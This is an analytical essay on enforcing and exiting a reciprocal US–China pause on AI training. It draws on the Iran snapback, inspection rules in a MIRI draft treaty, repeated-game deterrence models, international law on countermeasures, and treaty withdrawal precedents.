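If the complaint was still unresolved after the first 35 days and the complaining state considered the conduct "significant non-performance", that state could stop carrying out its own commitments or notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days after the notification unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but under this rule a veto could only help to bring the old ones back.

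The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use the rule in August 2020, arguing that the council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected, and most governments ignored the US announcement that the sanctions had returned.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began another attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran. By then Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, while the deal had capped its stockpile at 300 kg enriched to 3.67%. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which needed nine votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September (27 September in New York).

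Russia and China said this was invalid because the three European countries had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and had tried for years to resolve the matter. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared in a joint letter that the council's resolution had expired on schedule and that the sanctions had ended with it.

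The rule produced a result on a fixed date, but it could not make Russia and China, both permanent members, accept that result, and sanctions are weaker if those two countries don't apply them. In a dispute over an AI pause, China would probably be the accused or the accuser, so its refusal to accept the outcome would matter even more.

### A suspected breach under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a much faster procedure. Suppose the United States suspects that China has an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s. It notifies China, the Executive Council and the director-general of the treaty's technical body. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the chemical convention's ten days. Scher and colleagues think that even five days may be too long. At the speed assumed earlier, the cluster could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations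 in that time, more than the draft allows for a whole training run.

If Washington finds Beijing's explanation unconvincing, it can take the matter to the council, which may ask the technical body for documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. The draft sets no deadline for this stage. Washington can also request a challenge inspection without first asking for clarification. That would give Beijing less warning, which matters if the evidence is easy to erase.

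Once the council calls for an inspection, China must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. China could hardly remove 1,250 eight-chip servers unnoticed, but its engineers could delete a model or send a copy elsewhere over a network.

The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, who come from lists prepared beforehand. A territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That may be enough if intelligence agencies choose the targets well, but it is too few to check the thousands of ordinary buildings that could hold a cluster of 1,000 chips.

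China could also stop the inspection before it started. Article X requires a consensus of the council, on which both countries sit, and a proposal fails without one. Nothing in Article III excludes the accused from the decision. A finding that China had violated the agreement would presumably need China's vote too. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the chemical convention but reversed its rule. Under the convention, an inspection happens unless a large majority of other states stops it.

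But the two governments could agree to inspect a site in Malaysia, which would have no vote unless it joined the council. Challenge inspections would therefore be hardest to impose on the two countries most able to break the treaty.

Other provisions in the draft partly offset the veto. Inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously, without a vote each time, and the technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned. The veto matters most for hidden sites, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections. If the council deadlocked over inspecting one, each government would have to judge for itself, and the draft would let it act on "credible evidence" as a last resort.

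*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same deadlines but has a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and a majority can approve an inspection. China would need seven other members to join it to block one. This solves the veto problem, but the United States and China might both refuse to let 13 other governments decide who enters their military data centers.

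### If the judges cannot agree

When a pause has only two parties, the outcome of most contested cases depends on the default rule for when they disagree. If a suspicion lapses without agreement, the accused party can clear itself by voting no. If the suspicion stands, the accuser can establish a breach on its own, and the commission's review delays that finding but can't change it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 rivals, 40 cheaters and 95 honest rivals showed a suspicious sign. If every case ended in deadlock, the first rule would let all 40 cheaters escape, and the second would treat all 95 honest rivals as cheaters. Requiring two independent signs before anyone could bring a case would spare about nine in ten of those honest rivals and still catch most of the cheaters. Letting a suspicion stand by default is therefore much easier to defend when the accuser needs strong evidence to bring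 a case.

| After a deadlock | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The suspicion lapses | The accused, especially if it hides its work well | An accuser that is right |
| The suspicion stands | The accuser, and any government looking for a way out | An honest accused |
| The inspection goes ahead without a ruling | Honest governments on either side | A cheater, or a state with other secrets at the site |

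The first rule might suit China when it is the accused, since outsiders have fewer public records of its data centers, but it would suit China badly as the accuser, because China has no lead to protect it while the United States cheats. The second rule probably favors the United States, which has more chips to restart with. It would also give Beijing an easy way out of the pause if Beijing wanted one.

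The third rule seems best for a reciprocal pause, because it separates deciding whether to investigate from deciding whether someone is guilty. Washington and Beijing could appoint a standing panel of technical experts, with a chair from a third country whom both had accepted before any dispute. An inspection would go ahead unless the panel found the request abusive. The experts would then publish their findings, and the governments would decide whether a breach had occurred.

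The accused could still block an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can create a presumption that the state has committed the underlying violation. A similar rule here would make it harder to escape a finding by refusing access. The presumption should apply only to requests that the panel has approved; otherwise, an accuser could demand entry to every military base and treat each refusal as proof. The accused should also be able to rebut it, for instance by offering another way to check the site.

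The parties would also need a rule for the period before anyone decides whether a breach occurred. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, the checking side could demand that the other switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would protect the accuser if the investigation were slow, but it would be expensive for an honest party that had been accused, and it would not affect clusters the accuser hadn't found.

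### The 2026 incident channel

CBS News' account of the AI incident channel from the September summit mentions no deadline for a reply, no right to inspect and no body that could rule on a dispute. The channel resembles the Standing Consultative Commission in those respects, but the commission at least had named commissioners and regular sessions.

The two governments are willing to create standing bodies in other fields. A joint Board of Trade began work in the week of the summit, according to CBS News. A similar board for AI could meet regularly and keep records of each side's questions and answers. Inspections would be much harder to agree on, because they would require the US to open its data centers to foreign inspectors, and Trump told reporters after the summit that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

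## How strong should the response to a suspected breach be?

A government that suspects a breach usually has to decide how to respond before it can be certain. Doing too little about a real breach lets the rival keep what it gained, but overreacting to a false alarm may destroy a pause that both sides were keeping.

### A pause as a repeated game

Game theorists study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Political scientists have often described arms levels this way, as Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. In a pause, a state cooperates by keeping to the limits and defects by building beyond them. The usual payoffs, where more is better, are:

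| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 3 each | United States 0, China 5 |
| **The United States builds** | United States 5, China 0 | 1 each |

If the two sides play only once, each does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A pause lasts for many rounds, so each government can base its next move on the other's last one. Axelrod (2000) argues that this "shadow of the future" lets even selfish players cooperate, since they don't know when the game will end.

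The harshest rule is permanent retaliation, which means pausing until the other side builds once and then building forever. Let δ be the value of the next round compared with the present one. A state that keeps to the pause gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

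The threat therefore works if both governments value the next round at least half as much as the present one (δ ≥ 0.5). δ depends both on their patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. If leaders saw a 60% chance that someone would build a decisive AI system before then, δ could be at most 0.4, so even permanent retaliation would not deter them.

But the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. A cheater gains 2 points from a breach and loses 2 in each round of mutual building. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a breach if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. A short punishment also does less damage after a false alarm. At the invented false-alarm rate of 10% used earlier, a pause between two honest governments would probably end within a year if they retaliated permanently.

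### Tit-for-tat, generosity and contrition

Tit-for-tat is milder. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other did in the previous one. Two players who never make mistakes get 3 points every round, but one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose Washington mistakes a permitted Chinese training run for a forbidden one and restarts its labs for a quarter. In the next quarter, Beijing restarts its labs in reply, while Washington, which has seen China comply, pauses again. They keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until another mistake either restores the pause or leaves both countries' labs running.

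In the long run the average is lower still. Each move copies an earlier move, which copied one before it, and with any steady error rate the copies eventually lose all connection to the original cooperation. Each player is then as likely to build as to pause, independently of the other. The four outcomes each occur a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

This assumes that players mistake cooperation for defection as often as the reverse. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but lead to the same average.

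A player using generous tit-for-tat sometimes ignores a defection, and with these payoffs it can safely forgive about one in three. A single breach gains the cheater 2 points. If the other player retaliates, the cheater loses 3 points in the next round, because it gets 0 instead of 3. If retaliation follows two times in three, the expected loss is also 2, so occasional cheating gains nothing. If governments discount the future, retaliation has to be slightly more likely. At δ = 0.9, a government could forgive only about one breach in four.

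Generosity helps a great deal. If one move in 100 goes wrong, two generous players average 2.97 points per round. With the earlier example's error rates (10% false alarms and 20% missed breaches), two governments playing ordinary tit-for-tat would pause in two-thirds of rounds, while two generous ones would pause in seven-eighths.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, the player who made the mistake accepts the punishment. If an American lab exceeded the cap against orders, China would respond for one round and the United States would keep to the pause without retaliating. China would then see American compliance and return to the pause. Each side would lose one point in total from the mistake.

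Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these strategies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, which changes its move whenever the last payoff was low. A Pavlov player pauses every second round against a rival that always builds, so the rival averages 3 points, the same as it would get by cooperating.

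Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which are more like a lab disobeying its government than a misread satellite image. Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it is at fault. After a false alarm, Beijing would know that it had complied and would see the American response as an unprovoked breach. The accuser therefore needs to show some generosity in case the alarm is false, while a state responsible for an accidental breach needs to show contrition.

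A government may not know at first which kind of problem it faces. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) identify several sources of uncertainty in arms races in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, including deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, misinterpretation and poor control. A report of a large Chinese training run could reflect a lie, a bad estimate, a disagreement about what counts as one run, or a company acting outside the government's control. Only a lie clearly calls for punishment, so a government has good reason to ask about the run before retaliating.

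### If one breach could decide the race

All these strategies deter cheating by threatening to punish it in later rounds. If one undetected breach could bring a lasting advantage, the cheater might no longer care how the other side responded.

The model can include this. Suppose that a breach has a probability q of giving the cheater a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round. Otherwise the other side retaliates permanently and the cheater gets 1. Cheating doesn't pay if

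δ(1 − q) ≥ 1/2.

| Chance that a breach wins a permanent lead | Value of δ needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| Above 50% | No value is high enough |

Once a breach is more likely than not to succeed, no later punishment in this model can deter it, however patient the governments are.

Sytsma and Moon (2026), in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In their model, two states first choose how closely to supervise their own AI industries. They then decide in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). As AGI seems closer, less time remains to punish a cheater, so the threat of punishment deters less. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is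 more pessimistic. In its models, repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse.

Fear of catastrophe could help deter a breach. Sytsma and Moon find that a state partly deters itself if it expects to suffer from the danger it creates. If the risk of losing control of its AI led the cheater in the model above to value a permanent lead at only 3 a round, a δ of 0.67 would deter even a breach with a 50% chance of success. A government that thought the risk was small would still have to fear detection to be deterred.

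One remedy is to detect breaches earlier, and another is to lengthen breakout time. Suppose a secret project has a 30% chance each quarter of being discovered in time for the other side to respond. A project that needs one quarter would succeed 70% of the time, so no later punishment would deter it. If it needed four quarters, its chance of success would fall to about 24%, and a δ of 0.66 would be enough to deter it. The limits on chip stockpiles discussed earlier could therefore deter breaches more effectively than a harsher penalty.

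At the beginning, the two countries could limit a cheater's advantage at each stage by shutting down their largest clusters a tenth at a time, with each checking the other's last step before taking the next. Small steps give less protection once everything is shut down, because the cheater then chooses the size of the breach.

States can also reduce the fear of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose greater resilience to counter the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage. Sytsma and Moon suggest preparing measures that make a state's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand. The victim of a breach might struggle to impose these measures on a winner that was already much stronger.

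### An illustrative ladder of responses

A pause agreement could match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. In this hypothetical scale of responses, a standing panel of experts approves inspections, as proposed earlier.

| Response | Evidence required | What the accuser may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One sign from an agreed list | Ask for an explanation within five days | The answer checks out |
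| Inspection | Two independent signs, or an inadequate answer | Send experts to the site within 24 hours of the panel's approval | The experts report |
| Matched limited resumption | A confirmed forbidden run that the government knew of, failed to stop in time or used; or a refused inspection with no other check offered | Use as much training compute as the forbidden run did, or a fixed amount if its size is unknown | The rival stops and seals the model |
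| Sanctions | The breach continues 30 days after the finding, or a second one follows within a year | Restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment | Inspectors confirm compliance |
| Termination | A serious breach that continues despite sanctions, or a clear refusal to be bound | End the pause under its exit rules | The parties negotiate a new one |

The required evidence rises because mistakes become more costly. Let p be the probability that the rival has cheated, B the harm of failing to respond to a real breach, and C the harm of responding to an innocent rival. A response is worthwhile if

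p > C/(B + C).

Suppose that a needless inspection does half as much harm as an unanswered breach. The accuser should then be more than 33% sure of a breach before seeking an inspection. One sign in the earlier example gave 30%, so an inadequate answer could raise the probability above that threshold. If wrongly ending the pause did four times as much harm as an unanswered breach, the accuser would need to be more than 80% sure before ending it, and even two independent signs, at 77%, would fall short.

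Experts can estimate p, but B and C are political judgments. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives an example from the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the treaty the governments signed that year left out underground tests.

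A country that resumes training in response to a breach should match the amount of compute its rival used, not the length of the breach. If a Chinese lab secretly used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an American lab with 100,000 H100s could match it in about 35 hours. A month of training on the same chips would use about 20 times as much compute and give China grounds to respond in turn.

The American lab should probably keep the resulting model to itself. If the US responded to Chinese cheating by releasing better models, Chinese labs could learn from them.

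### Would one severe response deter more?

A single severe penalty would be simpler than a ladder of escalating responses. Both sides would know what a breach led to, and a cheater could not plan to finish a training run while its rival worked through queries and inspections. A government that dislikes confrontation can also use a ladder as an excuse to delay a serious response. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile, but it stayed in the treaty for another five years. If breakout took only a few weeks, there might not be time for several steps.

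A large penalty can also compensate for poor detection, but honest states pay for it too. Suppose that each check that appears to show a breach costs the accused F points. If checks catch a share d of cheaters and wrongly accuse a share f of honest states, the penalty deters a one-time gain of 2 when

(d − f) × F ≥ 2.

With 80% detection and 10% false alarms, F must be at least 2.9, and an honest state loses about 0.3 points per round on average. If detection falls to 20%, F must be 20, and an honest state loses 2 points per round, which leaves it with 1, the same as without a pause. Severe punishment therefore can't make up for very weak monitoring.

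A threat to end the pause over one slightly oversized run may be hard to believe, because carrying it out would punish the accuser too, by returning it to the race it had wanted to avoid. A government facing the maximum penalty would also have more reason to hide an accident than to report it. *Who's Driving?* (2025) lists graduated sanctions, along with credible verification and entry controls, among the conditions that would make cooperation on AGI more attractive than defection.

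A gradual response seems the better default, except after large breaches. If inspectors confirmed that the rival's government had ordered a run at least ten times over the cap, the accuser could go straight to limited resumption and sanctions. If the government then refused to seal the model, the accuser could end the pause. Requiring this much proof would protect honest states from the harshest penalties, and skipping the earlier steps would leave a cheater with little to gain by stalling.

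### What international law allows

If the pause is a binding treaty rather than a political pledge, a state that restarts because its rival cheated needs a legal justification. It could terminate the treaty for material breach, or it could justify restarting as a countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal but that the law permits in response to another state's illegal act. Chatham House, a British think tank, writes that the right to take countermeasures is generally considered part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject.

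Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a countermeasure must aim to bring the breaching state back into compliance, not to punish it. The injured state must normally ask the breaching state to comply first, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may act sooner if its rights are in urgent danger. The countermeasure must end once the breaching state complies, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

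According to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and an injured state that responds disproportionately can be responsible for a violation of its own. In the Danube dispute, the International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its dams. But it held that Czechoslovakia had itself acted unlawfully by diverting the river, which was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

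These rules create two difficulties for a pause. First, they allow countermeasures only against an actual breach, so if the United States restarted training on suspicion alone and China turned out to be innocent, the United States would be in breach. Second, a countermeasure should, as far as possible, let the state taking it return to its obligations afterward. A lab can stop training again, but the model it trained will still exist. Sealing the American model along with the Chinese one would partly solve this.

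The parties can also write their own rules, which then take priority over most of the general ones. The treaty could state that matched resumption after a confirmed finding of a breach is lawful, so that nobody would have to argue about proportionality during a crisis. It could not authorize force that the UN Charter prohibits, because the Charter's limits on force override any conflicting treaty.

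### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft allows much stronger responses than countermeasures. Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Scher and colleagues count cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers among these actions. They may target states outside the agreement as well as its members.

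Under the draft, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it should minimize harm to civilians.

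Scher and colleagues argue that states would act against such a threat whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think writing the threat into the treaty strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. Their argument is strongest when a country has refused every limit and is close to building something catastrophic.

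It is much weaker for a dispute between the United States and China. The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", and the state that wants to act judges its own evidence. Most officials would probably find two independent signs credible, but in the earlier example nearly a quarter of the rivals who showed both were innocent. The draft also presumes that an oversized run is aimed at superintelligence, so a strike could follow from the size of a run alone.

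The Executive Council reviews each action only afterward, too late to prevent a mistake. It can impose penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, but if American missiles hit Horinger, Washington could presumably veto a finding against itself. The draft also forbids reprisals against "measured" actions, but Beijing could deny that the strike was measured.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and many governments deny that a state may use force against a danger that is not yet imminent. States outside the treaty would not have consented to its rules.

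A threat to use force may not be credible anyway. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, discusses a similar idea, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI. The essay argues that this threat is not believable because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A reciprocal pause would do better to leave force out of its list of responses. Both countries would keep whatever right of self-defense they already have, but neither would have an agreed text to cite as justification for a strike.

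### Trade restrictions as leverage

Trade restrictions are less dangerous than force and easier to reverse. Salib and Goldstein propose threatening China with "throttling" before a pause begins, to persuade it to accept one.

However, China can retaliate. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and it restricted their export in 2025. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026) describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as "massive" and effective, and reports that Trump backed down. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the American AI boom depends on China for many data center components. A strong trade threat could therefore slow American labs as well.

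Washington has also weakened its own threat. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume some advanced chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip for a 25% share. Beijing might conclude that Washington will trade the controls away, and so wait for better terms. But the deals also show that Washington is willing to ease controls when it gets something in return, which would make an offer to China more believable.

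Threatening to withhold H200s does little if Beijing is already turning them away. The November rules on remote access probably provide more leverage, because Chinese companies have been training models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts a transactional approach to such controls with strict enforcement, and expects something in between. Partial enforcement would make the rules a poor threat and an unreliable reward.

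If Washington imposed every available restriction to bring China into a pause and then kept them all in place, it would have nothing left to threaten China with if it later cheated. Washington could ease the controls in stages, perhaps after each year of confirmed compliance, and bring them back after a confirmed breach, much as the UN sanctions on Iran returned. Beijing would probably want the same protection and make its rare earth exports depend on American compliance.

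## When may a state withdraw?

A government may want to leave a pause that its rival has kept, for example because a third country is about to overtake them both. Many arms control treaties allow this through a supreme-interest clause, whose standard wording goes back to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963.

### The parts of the clause

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has a typical withdrawal clause. Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

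| Part of the clause | Who judges it |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary events have happened | The state that wants to leave |
| The events relate to the treaty's subject | The state that wants to leave, though others may dispute it |
| The events have jeopardized its supreme interests | That state alone |
| It gave notice in time | Anyone who can check the dates |
| It stated its reasons | Anyone can see that it gave reasons, but nobody has to find them convincing |

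The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the withdrawing state. The Security Council has three months to react, but the state doesn't need its approval to leave. If Beijing left an AI pause because Washington had taxed Chinese cars, Washington could fairly object that the reason had nothing to do with AI. But it would probably have no court to take the complaint to, and Chinese labs could restart while it objected.

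### Breach and changed circumstances

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides two other exits, which depend less on the departing state's opinion. Under Article 60, a material breach by one party to a two-state treaty lets the other end or suspend it. If more than two states have joined, the innocent parties can end the treaty only by unanimous agreement. A state acting alone can only suspend its own obligations, and usually only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as an example of the second condition, and an AI pause would probably qualify too.

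An exit under Article 60, like a countermeasure, requires an actual breach, but a government can use the supreme-interest clause without accusing anyone. It can also use both exits at once, as the United States did in 2019 when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal.

Article 62 lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the end of communism, the dams' shrinking economic value and new environmental knowledge met this test. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

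Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet the Article 62 test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating a pause today would foresee this danger. The more thoroughly the negotiators discussed it, the harder it would be to invoke Article 62 later, so they should include a right to withdraw in this case in the agreement.

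If the pause is only a political pledge, there is no treaty to leave, and either government may restart the same day. It can still promise to give notice first, as Eisenhower did when the American commitment not to test lapsed in 1959. A public promise that a state meant as legally binding, like France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, is harder to withdraw. The International Law Commission concluded in 2006 that a state may not revoke such a promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on what the promise says about ending, whether other states relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A government could therefore make withdrawal easier to justify by promising to pause only "for as long as China does".

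### Three disputed or unwelcome exits

#### The United States and the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. In a public statement that Finke quotes, he said that the treaty made it harder for the United States to protect itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The extraordinary events were therefore weapons programs that had been developing for years in countries outside the treaty.

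President Putin called the United States' decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but accepted that the treaty gave it the right to do so. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty, which had never entered into force. A day later, American builders broke ground on missile interceptor silos in Alaska. The United States had respected the notice period but had also used it to prepare for this construction.

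George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, although the Senate had approved the treaty in 1972. Other governments must normally accept a withdrawal notice from a competent representative, such as a head of state, according to a legal commentary cited in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019). China would therefore probably have to treat an American president's withdrawal from an AI pause as valid even if Congress objected.

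A notice period gives institutions at home time to intervene. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the notice needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked it in March 2017, before the withdrawal took effect.

#### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had asked to visit two sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed. It complained that the inspectors were biased and objected to a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Russia, Britain and the United States, which hold the official copies of the treaty, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would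 have taken effect.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was lifting the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice and would be out of the treaty the next day. It counted about 89 days of the required notice period as having passed in 1993, which left only one. Its critics replied that the notice period had to start again, which would have kept North Korea bound until April. Helfer points out that the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect. But the convention has no rule on whether a state can suspend a notice and resume it ten years later.

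The other parties never formally settled North Korea's status. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal, and Finke reports that the United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. Even a valid withdrawal would not have excused earlier violations, because it ends a state's obligations only from the day it takes effect.

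An AI pause agreement could prevent this dispute by letting a state revoke its withdrawal notice but requiring any new notice to run for the full period. Otherwise, Washington or Beijing could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and later leave with one day's notice.

#### Russia and New START

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty. It also blamed US support for Ukraine, alleging that this extended to Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data as a countermeasure.

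Russia could have been within its rights under Article 60 if the United States had committed a material breach, but nobody had the authority to decide whether there had been one. Russia promised to keep to the limits on nuclear forces until the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed.

A similar suspension would do more damage to an AI pause, because satellites can count missile silos but not training runs. If China suspended inspections but promised to respect the training cap, the United States would have little beyond China's word to show that it was complying. The terms should therefore let a state suspend inspections only after a confirmed breach by the other side. They should treat any other refusal of inspections as a refusal to cooperate, not as a milder form of withdrawal.

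### Twelve months or four?

The published AI proposals use the supreme-interest clause but disagree about how hard it should be to leave.

| Agreement | Notice | Must the state give its reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes |
| New START | 3 months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Yes |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Left open |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | No |

(Finke's survey gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a notice period of six months, but Article X says three.)

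The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, to help the others make sure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either disable every group of chips larger than 16 H100s and equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines, or hand them over to control approved by the Executive Council. After it leaves, it can still face the draft's Protective Actions, which include military strikes.

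Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country left in order to race, others would follow. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same withdrawal terms.

A great power could hardly use this exit. To leave, the United States would have to disable or give up nearly every large AI data center in the country, including those that only serve customers. China could veto any arrangement to hand over the chips instead of destroying them. A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips first. It might keep them, stop cooperating and dare the others to attack, or it might stay in the treaty and cheat.

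The draft's claim over states that have left has some precedent. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investors for 10 to 20 years after a party ends the treaty. A pause could apply the same idea more modestly, for instance by letting inspectors stay for six months after a state withdraws. But a duty to accept inspectors is much easier to justify in law than a duty to accept missile strikes.

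Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time it opened.

Suppose that an outsider builds a site in four months and then trains for 145 days on 100,000 H100s. Under a four-month notice period, if the United States gives notice on the first day of construction and has the same number of chips, both finish on the same day. If the United States notices the site two months late, it finishes two months behind. With 300,000 H100s, however, the United States would need 48 days to train, so it would finish about five weeks ahead even after noticing the site two months late. Under a 12-month notice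 period, the outsider would finish more than three months before the United States could begin training.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically reach the frontier, citing controversial uses of such clauses and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd model, because it did allow parties to leave. Any party could end it as early as the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan gave notice at the first opportunity. Without a withdrawal clause, the parties could still end the pause by consent, and a state could still invoke a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances under Articles 60 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 56, a treaty without an exit clause is presumed not to allow withdrawal, unless a state shows that the parties meant to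 allow it or that the nature of the treaty implies it.

### Three tests

#### A third country catches up

This is the event that Finke had in mind, and it closely resembles the American case against the ABM Treaty. It is clearly related to AI, but it may not be very extraordinary, because Scher and colleagues expect that a pause confined to the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

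Under Finke's terms, either party could leave in time to stay ahead of a third country. Under the MIRI draft, leaving would be pointless because the departing state would lose the chips it needed to compete. The draft relies instead on denying chips to the third country, imposing sanctions on it and, as a last resort, using force. These measures might work against a small state that imports all its chips. If they failed, neither member could leave and still compete.

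#### A secret project is suspected

A state cannot invoke Article 60 on suspicion alone, but it can invoke the supreme-interest clause, which lets it decide for itself. Withdrawal is still a poor remedy, because the rival can keep training in the meantime. If China were secretly training on 10,000 H100s, it could perform another 4 × 10²⁵ operations during Finke's four-month notice period. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would spend a year shutting down its own data centers while China's hidden ones kept running. A government in that position would do better to use the inspections and matched resumption described earlier.

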